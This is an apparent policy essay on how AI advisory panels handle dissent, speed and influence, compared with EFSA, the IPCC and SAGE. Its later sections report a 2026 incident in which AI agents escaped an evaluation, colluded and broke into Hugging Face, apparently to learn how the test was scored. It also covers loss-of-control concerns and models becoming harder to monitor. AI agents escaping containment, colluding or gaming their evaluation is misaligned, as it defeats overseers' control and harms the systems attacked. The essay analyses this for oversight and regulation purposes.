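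In April 2023 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) cut its estimate of the safe daily intake of bisphenol A, a chemical in some plastics, to 0.2 billionths of a gram per kilogram of body weight, 20,000 times lower than before. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment arrived at a figure 1,000 times higher than EFSA's new one, and the European Medicines Agency also disagreed with EFSA's method. The agencies explained their disagreement in joint documents. EFSA had relied on an increase in certain immune cells in mice, and the other two bodies doubted that the increase showed harm to people. The agencies did not settle the question, but officials could see exactly which judgement they had to make, and at the end of 2024 the European Commission banned bisphenol A in most materials that touch food.

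The AI panels have no such duty. If the EU panel found a model dangerous and the UN Panel or a national AI institute did not, nobody would have to explain the difference. The panels could agree to write joint documents without any new law, and shared members would make the drafting easier. Bengio should probably leave the drafting to others, since he would be on both sides.

### The International AI Safety Report

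Of the three AI panels, only the writers of the International AI Safety Report have a published procedure for disagreement. Under this procedure, which the UK government summarises in an official notice, *International AI Safety Report* (2024), the writers should acknowledge where and why experts in the wider field disagree, and present the debate objectively. They should work together towards a consensus, but can note dissenting views in the text if differences remain.

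The first of these rules has shaped the reports. In the first edition, Bengio's team wrote that some experts considered a loss of control over AI implausible, others thought it likely, and a third group saw it as a modest risk that deserved attention because the harm would be severe. Bengio and colleagues took a similar approach in 2026 to AI progress up to 2030, giving a reason for each possible path. Shortages of data or energy could slow progress, and AI systems that speed up AI research could accelerate it. Readers therefore learn what the argument is about, which is more than most consensus texts offer, but not how many experts take each side. A view held by half the field can look the same as one held by a few people.

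The rule on dissent within the group is much weaker, because the writers may note dissenting views but do not have to. The chair is ultimately responsible for the report, and the writers incorporated reviewers' comments "where appropriate". A general disclaimer states that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual contributor or any government. Contributors therefore do not have to defend every sentence, but the disclaimer does not show readers which sentences a contributor would not defend.

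The Safety Report's reviewers included dozens of civil society groups and companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The IPCC publishes its reviewers' comments and the authors' replies. If the Safety Report did the same, outsiders could see which findings the companies had contested and whether the writers had changed them in response.

### The UN Panel's broad consensus

The UN Panel describes its task as documenting "international scientific consensus and disagreements", but it has not published a method for documenting disagreements. The UN General Assembly resolution that created the panel provides for it to discuss its work with governments up to twice a year, but only through its two co-chairs, so a member who disagreed with both would have no formal way to tell the Assembly.

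According to the disclaimer in the United Nations report, the text represents a broad consensus and "no member is expected to endorse every single point". Tucker and colleagues criticised this as a "smoothed broad consensus". They quoted the disclaimer as stating that no member endorses every point, which is a stronger claim. Their criticism is still right, because the actual wording would fit a panel whose 40 members agreed about everything or one where each member rejected a different chapter.

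Tucker and colleagues asked the panel to publish its threshold for declaring consensus and how it handles minority positions. They wanted it to set out the competing views, and the basis for each, when members disagree. They also asked for meeting summaries and records of deliberation. The first two requests are easy to meet and overdue. If detailed records named speakers, members living under authoritarian governments might say less. Summaries without names would avoid this.

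The panel has already shown that it can explain a disagreement well. Its report lists seven areas in which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including jobs, the environment and the criminal use of biology. The panel explains that forecasts of economic growth diverge because economists make different assumptions about how fast firms will adopt AI and how many new tasks it will create, so an official who reads the report knows which facts to watch. Loss of control is not on the list, although few questions divide AI researchers more. The panel offers the seven areas only as examples, so the omission may mean little, but it resembles the IPCC's treatment of ice in 2007 closely enough that the next report should include loss of control.

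A consensus can also settle a question without readers noticing. Salvaggio, who objected that the UN Panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who build it, compared the wording with earlier official definitions. In 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, defined AI systems as working towards "human-defined objectives". It dropped "human-defined" in 2023, and the UN Panel's definition does not mention objectives at all. Salvaggio sees Bengio's outlook in the change, but there is no public evidence of who drafted the panel's definition or whether anyone objected. Forty people could easily have agreed to a sentence that most of them regarded as a formality. A short note on the alternatives they had considered would have answered him.

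### Silence and majorities in the EU panel

The European Commission's regulation sets voting thresholds for the EU panel but makes no provision for dissent. It does not require the panel to publish vote results, and it gives outvoted members no right to attach an opinion. EFSA's experts have had that right for more than 20 years under another EU law.

This matters most near the threshold. If 31 members support an alert, the AI Office receives it as the warning of the whole panel, but if only 30 do, the office receives nothing and may never learn that half the panel suspected a danger. A dissenter cannot easily go to the press instead, because members must keep such information confidential when they learn it through their work, and the Commission can dismiss those who don't. Confidentiality is reasonable for company secrets, but it makes an official route for dissent more necessary than it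 is at the IPCC, whose authors work from published research.

The silence procedure, which counts silence as consent, could also hide disagreement. If the secretariat circulates a draft opinion and 15 members approve it, five object and 40 do not reply, the panel could adopt the opinion by 55 votes to five, though only a quarter of its members had said they agreed. The procedure suits routine matters, such as the date of a hearing. For an opinion on a model's risks, the panel should count only the members who replied, and publish how many did not.

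The panel can still fix much of this itself, because the regulation leaves the details of voting to the rules of procedure and allows the panel to add more specific steps for alerts. Those rules must be public, but none appeared to have been published by early December 2026. The European Commission's page on the panel, updated on 5 November, includes the members' declarations but no rules, and the Commission's account of the panel's 23 November meeting does not mention any. Uuk reports that two neighbouring bodies moved faster, with the Advisory Forum adopting its rules on 16 November and the AI Board endorsing new ones two days later.

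The panel could copy EFSA's rule on minority opinions almost word for word. It could also let any 20 members, the number that can already request company documents, send the AI Office a signed note of concern when an alert falls short of 31 votes. The note would have no legal force, so it would not weaken the majority rule that protects companies from a few alarmed experts. The AI Office would have to agree to both changes through the secretariat, and it has good reason to do so if it wants to hear about dangers early.

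## How fast panels report and whether decisions follow

A signed dissent or a careful range of probabilities is of little use to a regulator who receives it after making the decision. To report sooner, panels usually have to accept less review, and even a prompt report may not affect the decision.

### The time that review takes

The IPCC's 2021 report on the physical science of climate change took more than three years, from its 234 authors' first meeting in June 2018 to publication in August 2021. They worked through about 78,000 comments on their drafts. They stopped accepting new research at the end of January 2021, so their newest evidence was about six months old when the report came out.

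A delay like that matters more for AI. The UN Panel cites a doubling every four to seven months in the length of software tasks that AI systems can handle. At that pace, a report based on six-month-old evidence would describe systems that handle tasks only about 35% to 55% as long as current ones can.

At the other extreme, SAGE met to discuss the Omicron variant within a week of South Africa reporting it on 24 November 2021. Its modellers could not wait for good data on the variant's severity, which is partly why their December scenarios turned out too pessimistic.

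The International AI Safety Report supplements its annual edition with shorter, faster updates. Two "key updates" came out in October and November 2025, between the January 2025 and February 2026 editions, so officials could read about AI companies' new safeguards against biological misuse that autumn instead of waiting for the next annual edition. The updates received less review. The acknowledgements in the second, which the UK government published, list three people who commented, besides the international advisory panel. More than 100 experts contribute to the annual edition.

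The UN Panel took about four months from its first meeting to its Preliminary Report. Secretary-General António Guterres said the panel had delivered "in record time", according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). The panel had to finish before governments discussed the report in Geneva. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) plans to keep updating the report through the year, so an early mistake would do less harm than in a report that stands for seven years.

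Research on preprints, papers posted online before a journal has reviewed them, gives some idea of what a panel loses by hurrying. In 2022 Liam Brierley and colleagues compared preprints from the first months of the pandemic with the versions journals later published. The conclusions in the abstract changed in 17.2% of papers on Covid-19 and 7.2% of other papers, but most of the changes did not alter the overall message. The study left out preprints that never reached a journal, which were probably worse, but it still suggests that a panel would usually do better to publish early and make corrections later than to wait a year.

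### How to tell whether advice had any influence

A report's influence is the difference between what a government did and what it would have done without the report. Nobody can observe what it would have done, so researchers look for signs of influence instead.

Citations are the easiest evidence of influence to count. In 2021 Yian Yin and colleagues examined policy documents about the pandemic and found that those citing scientific papers came mostly from international bodies such as the World Health Organization, and much less often from national governments. National officials may use research without citing it, so citation counts can miss influence. They can also include reports cited only to justify a decision already made.

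A citation in a court judgment is stronger evidence of a panel's influence than other citations are. In 2007 the IPCC reported that rich countries would have to cut emissions by 25% to 40% from 1990 levels by 2020 to meet an ambitious climate target. The range appeared in a box inside a chapter, not in the summary that governments approve. In December 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court relied on it when it upheld an order that the Netherlands cut emissions by at least 25% by the end of 2020. The ruling came 12 years after the report, so an evaluation of the box's influence after five years would have missed its most important effect.

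A second method is to look for a decision-maker who changed position just after a report. On 4 March 1988 the head of DuPont, the largest maker of ozone-destroying gases, told American senators that the evidence did not justify ending production. On 15 March a panel of more than 100 scientists reported that the ozone layer had thinned over populated parts of the northern hemisphere. Nine days later DuPont announced that it would phase the gases out. Few cases are this clear, and even here the panel may only have brought the decision forward, because governments had already agreed in 1987 to limit the gases and DuPont was developing substitutes.

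Randomised experiments can establish cause much better. Jonas Hjort and colleagues worked with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities and told some mayors, chosen at random, about research showing that reminder letters persuade people to pay their taxes. Their 2021 article reports that this raised the share of municipalities using such letters by 10 percentage points. This suggests that evidence alone can change policy, at least when the policy is cheap and few people oppose it. A similar experiment isn't possible for a report on frontier AI, because no one can randomly choose which of the world's governments receive it.

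Attributing policies to a panel's advice is harder still because governments tend to commission advice on matters they already want to act on. They had already adopted the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C when they asked the IPCC to report on it, so some of the policies that followed would probably have come anyway. The effects of advice can also be too gradual to trace. Carol Weiss, who studied how officials use research, argued in the 1970s that research more often changes how officials think about a problem than settles a particular choice.

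### Two assessments of acid rain

Ronald Mitchell, William Clark and colleagues compared many global environmental assessments in a 2006 book and concluded that most had little direct effect on policy. The influential ones tended to involve their intended users throughout, so that officials understood and trusted the results before publication.

By contrast, the final assessment from the US research programme on acid rain came too late to guide legislators as intended. Congress set up the ten-year programme in 1980, and it cost more than $500 million and produced a great deal of good science. Some interim results reached legislators, but the final assessment appeared after Congress had passed the 1990 law to cut the pollution.

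In Europe, a much smaller group at a research institute near Vienna built a computer model called RAINS. It estimated how much acid each area's soils and lakes could tolerate and where cutting emissions would cost least. Diplomats used its estimates of what proposed national limits would achieve to negotiate a 1994 treaty on sulphur. The European governments had already agreed to cooperate, so the model had a more receptive audience than the American programme did. Still, an answer during the negotiations was clearly more useful to the diplomats than a better answer would have been a year later.

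### How "following the science" blurred responsibility

Close contact with decision-makers also carries the risk that they will present political judgments as scientific ones. In the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, British ministers repeatedly said that they were following, or being guided by, the science, though scientists had no special authority to decide how many school days or jobs a prevented infection was worth.

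The Institute for Government, a London think tank, concluded in 2020 that ministers had relied on SAGE, the UK government's scientific advisory group for emergencies, to fill gaps in their own strategy. Chris Whitty, England's Chief Medical Officer, told the Covid-19 inquiry in 2023 that he and others had at first welcomed the government's phrase "following the science", but that it soon became a "millstone". If the policy failed, the public could blame the scientists, who had not chosen it.

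The phrase may also have discouraged ministers from questioning advice. Matt Hancock, then health secretary, told MPs in 2021 that he regretted not overruling the early advice about whether people without symptoms spread the virus. His account conveniently moves part of the blame to his advisers, but the House of Commons committees that heard it also found little evidence that ministers had challenged the advice enough.

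An AI regulator could also avoid responsibility by pointing out that the panel had issued no warning. That would be misleading in the EU, because a warning there needs 31 votes and the panel may have seen few of a company's documents.

### What changed when SAGE published its papers

The public could not check whether ministers had followed SAGE's advice until it was published. In April 2020 Patrick Vallance, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, told a parliamentary committee that the government would publish SAGE's minutes and the names of its participants once it stopped meeting about the emergency. SAGE kept meeting until early 2022, so under that plan the public would have waited about two years.

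The government gave two main reasons for withholding the scientists' names and minutes. It said ministers needed to consider advice before others argued about it, and security officials thought that naming the scientists could expose them to lobbying or threats. The second concern was serious, as several well-known advisers later received abuse. But under pressure from Parliament and the press, the government released most of the names on 4 May 2020 and the first large batch of minutes on 29 May.

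By then the minutes of the first meeting, on 22 January, were 128 days old. Outsiders had been unable to see the 16 March estimate, that cases were doubling every five to six days, for more than ten weeks. Earlier publication might have let researchers elsewhere challenge it, though even a week's delay would have been long for an epidemic that was doubling about every three days.

Publication had its most visible effect that autumn. On 12 October, hours after Boris Johnson announced a new system of local restrictions, the government published the minutes of SAGE's 21 September meeting, which had shortlisted a brief lockdown. The next day the opposition leader, Keir Starmer, cited SAGE in calling for one. Ministers could no longer suggest that they were only following scientific advice.

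The minutes changed the political argument within a day, but Johnson rejected Starmer's proposal and the policy stayed the same. The second lockdown came only after infections and hospital admissions had risen further. Nobody appears to have measured whether SAGE's members wrote more cautiously once they knew the public would soon read the minutes.

### From the July breach to METR's report

The AI panels faced their first emergency in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's timeline lists about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). Anthropic then disclosed similar break-ins by its models.

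European officials reacted before either panel did. On 31 July, senior Commission officials said that AI developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026). A day later, Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) reported that the Commission was discussing cybersecurity with OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August.

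METR published its investigation of the breach that month. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and that about 700 had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. So the first detailed outside account came from a private organisation that investigated with the company's permission. The official panels had no investigators of their own.

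### What the UN Panel claimed, and what it left open

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September. The brief drew on METR's investigation, the two companies' disclosures and wider research, so its account of the breach does not independently confirm METR's. The panel also added a broader interpretation.

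The panel defined loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that researchers had long named three conditions for loss of control: a goal that conflicts with what people want, the ability to pursue that goal, and surroundings that allow it. He said all three had now occurred together outside a laboratory. The panel concluded that stopping these agents gave no assurance that people could control more capable ones.

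In its brief, the UN Scientific Panel on AI gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control, and it stressed that this uncertainty was not evidence that the systems would remain controllable. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) quotes passages from the brief recording that some experts find human extinction plausible and others think it highly unlikely. Reporting this uncertainty improves on the Preliminary Report, whose list of unsettled questions left out loss of control.

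The panel described practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, such as reporting incidents and having outsiders examine them, but made no recommendations. It also noted that no single company or country sees enough AI incidents to recognise every pattern. This comes close to recommending a shared reporting system, but it leaves governments to decide whether they want one.

### How people received the brief

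The panel's most dramatic line spread the most widely. The panel said in its press release that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", and Xinhua repeated the claim in the headline of its article, *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026). The headline did not mention that the panel had declined to predict a severe loss of control.

Two days after the brief appeared, Bengio spoke to the UN Security Council alongside the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. Stanciuc writes that Bengio called for licensing frontier AI and told ambassadors that the dangers were "real and imminent". He may have meant more attacks like those of the summer. But the brief gave no timing for the gravest danger, and the panel is not supposed to prescribe policy. Ambassadors could easily have mistaken his personal views for the panel's findings. A co-chair who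 also wants to campaign should say clearly which role he is speaking in.

The brief probably did not cause the meeting. France had convened it during the General Assembly's busiest week, and gathering three chief executives in two days would have been hard. More likely, the panel and the council both responded to the same incidents and aimed for the same week.

On 3 October, Lebanon's National Human Rights Commission also took up the brief on its own initiative, discussing in *When AI Agents Cross the Line* (2026) what the panel's warning meant for human rights. This is a small sign that the brief reached officials outside the countries that build frontier models, but it doesn't show that the brief changed any decision.

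Tucker and colleagues, the sharpest critics, argued that the agents had done what their design encouraged, because OpenAI had given them a fixed goal and weak constraints. In their view, the panel had treated a company's misconduct as a technical mystery about its models, which drew attention away from legal liability. The panel mentioned liability, but also raised doubts about how to prove causation and how a firm could pay for very large losses.

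The criticism is right that a company can be responsible for harm whether or not its model had unwanted goals, but it is less convincing as an objection to studying those goals. The panel itself called neglected cybersecurity the immediate lesson, and a court can make OpenAI pay for a breach without learning how to prevent the next one. Better containment would solve the problem if weak containment was the only cause, but if training also produces agents that look for ways around containment, each new model may need stronger containment than the last.

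### The cost of publishing an unedited version

The panel released the brief as an "advance unedited version", a label the UN uses for documents its editors have not finished. According to Xinhua, it did so to make the text available to leaders gathering in New York.

Reporting quickly has led to some visible errors. The press release repeats a sentence within a quotation from panel member Qinghua Lu, and the panel's web page gives the brief two slightly different titles. These errors are harmless, but they make a scientific body look careless.

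The critics found a more serious problem, an inconsistency in the panel's language. The panel had warned readers that words such as "goal" and "try" were shorthand and did not imply a humanlike mind, yet it also wrote that agents "willingly took the risk of getting no reward", which sounds like a claim about motives. A careful editor might have caught this and deprived the critics of one of their better examples. Editing would not have changed their main objection, which was to the panel's choice of subject and emphasis.

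The early release was still probably worth it, because an October brief would have missed both the leaders' meetings and the Security Council. The panel also promised to post revised versions at the same address and to list the earlier ones, so readers will see what it changes.

### What the EU panel added to the Commission's questions

The EU panel held a special meeting on 9 October, ten weeks after Commission officials first commented on the incidents. Members discussed the loss of control, whether models were becoming harder to monitor, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. The European Commission lists these subjects on the panel's page but does not give the members' conclusions there.

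Bot Mutiny's news report *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) fills part of the gap. It summarises a Euronews article saying the experts warned that many incidents might go unreported and that more capable models tended to drift further from their design objectives. This is a second-hand account on a minor website, and a panel should not leave the public to learn its views that way. SAGE's early secrecy caused the same problem.

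The panel did not prompt the Commission's first requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told members in her opening remarks that the requests had already gone to the providers of the most advanced models, as Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. They covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. The AI Office had found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered were insufficient. It was also under pressure from critics in the EU who complained about the pace of enforcement, as Uuk noted three days before the meeting.

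The panel's influence is easier to see in the European Commission's requests after 9 October, to which the Commission says members contributed questions. Uuk reports that by late November the Commission had asked both companies for more details, including about reports that new models were becoming technically harder to monitor. The panel had discussed that subject, so it may well have suggested the question. But Commission staff might have put monitoring on the October agenda because they already planned to ask about it. A public list of the panel's questions, released once secrecy is no longer needed, would show whether this one came from the panel.

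The panel met in person for the first time on 23 November. The Commission's account of the meeting does not mention a recommendation to open a formal case.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a spokesperson who said the Commission had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies. If an investigation relies on an answer to one of the panel's questions, the panel will have made a real difference to it. For now, the public evidence goes little further than the table below.

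| Date in 2026 | Event | Evidence of a panel's influence |
|---|---|---|
| 31 July to 1 August | Commission comments on the incidents and talks to both companies | None, since neither panel had reported on them |
| August | METR publishes its investigation | None, though the UN Panel later used it |
| 23 September | Security Council discusses loss of control | Weak, since the brief was only two days old |
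| By 9 October | Commission sends its first requests | None from the special meeting, which came later |
| October to November | Commission asks further questions | Good, since the Commission credits the EU panel |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports planned investigations | Indirect at most |

### Does the AI Act cover a model under test?

Even if the panel's science is sound, the investigations may fail because the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market or into service. Lawmakers wanted to support innovation and respect the freedom of science, according to one of the Act's recitals, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu.

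Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and that its drafters had never imagined agents escaping from tests. A Commission official replied anonymously that the Commission would not police tests as such. The official said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Bot Mutiny adds that the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

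The comparison makes good sense as policy, because people outside a laboratory never agreed to take part in its experiments, but it fits the Act's text less well. The exemption depends on whether the company has released the model, and an accidental escape is not an ordinary release. Lawmakers excluded "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, but the Act defines such testing as something a developer does to gather data, which hardly describes agents that were supposed to stay in a simulation.

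The Commission could also argue, as Apollo Research does, that the Act can apply once a company deploys an AI system internally, even if no customer ever uses it. That argument is weaker here because the agents were being evaluated rather than doing the company's everyday work. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents might instead count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. This argument seems stronger when a company already sells closely related models, because it must assess the risks of those anyway.

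Virkkunen maintains that the existing rules can deal with rogue systems, according to Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026). The companies will be able to contest that under procedural rules that took effect on 10 August, which let them see the file and answer preliminary findings before the Commission imposes a fine of up to 3% of yearly sales (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*). If the EU's courts then accepted Scannell's reading, the Commission could not punish either company for what happened during these tests, however good the panel's questions had been, and lawmakers would have to amend the Act.
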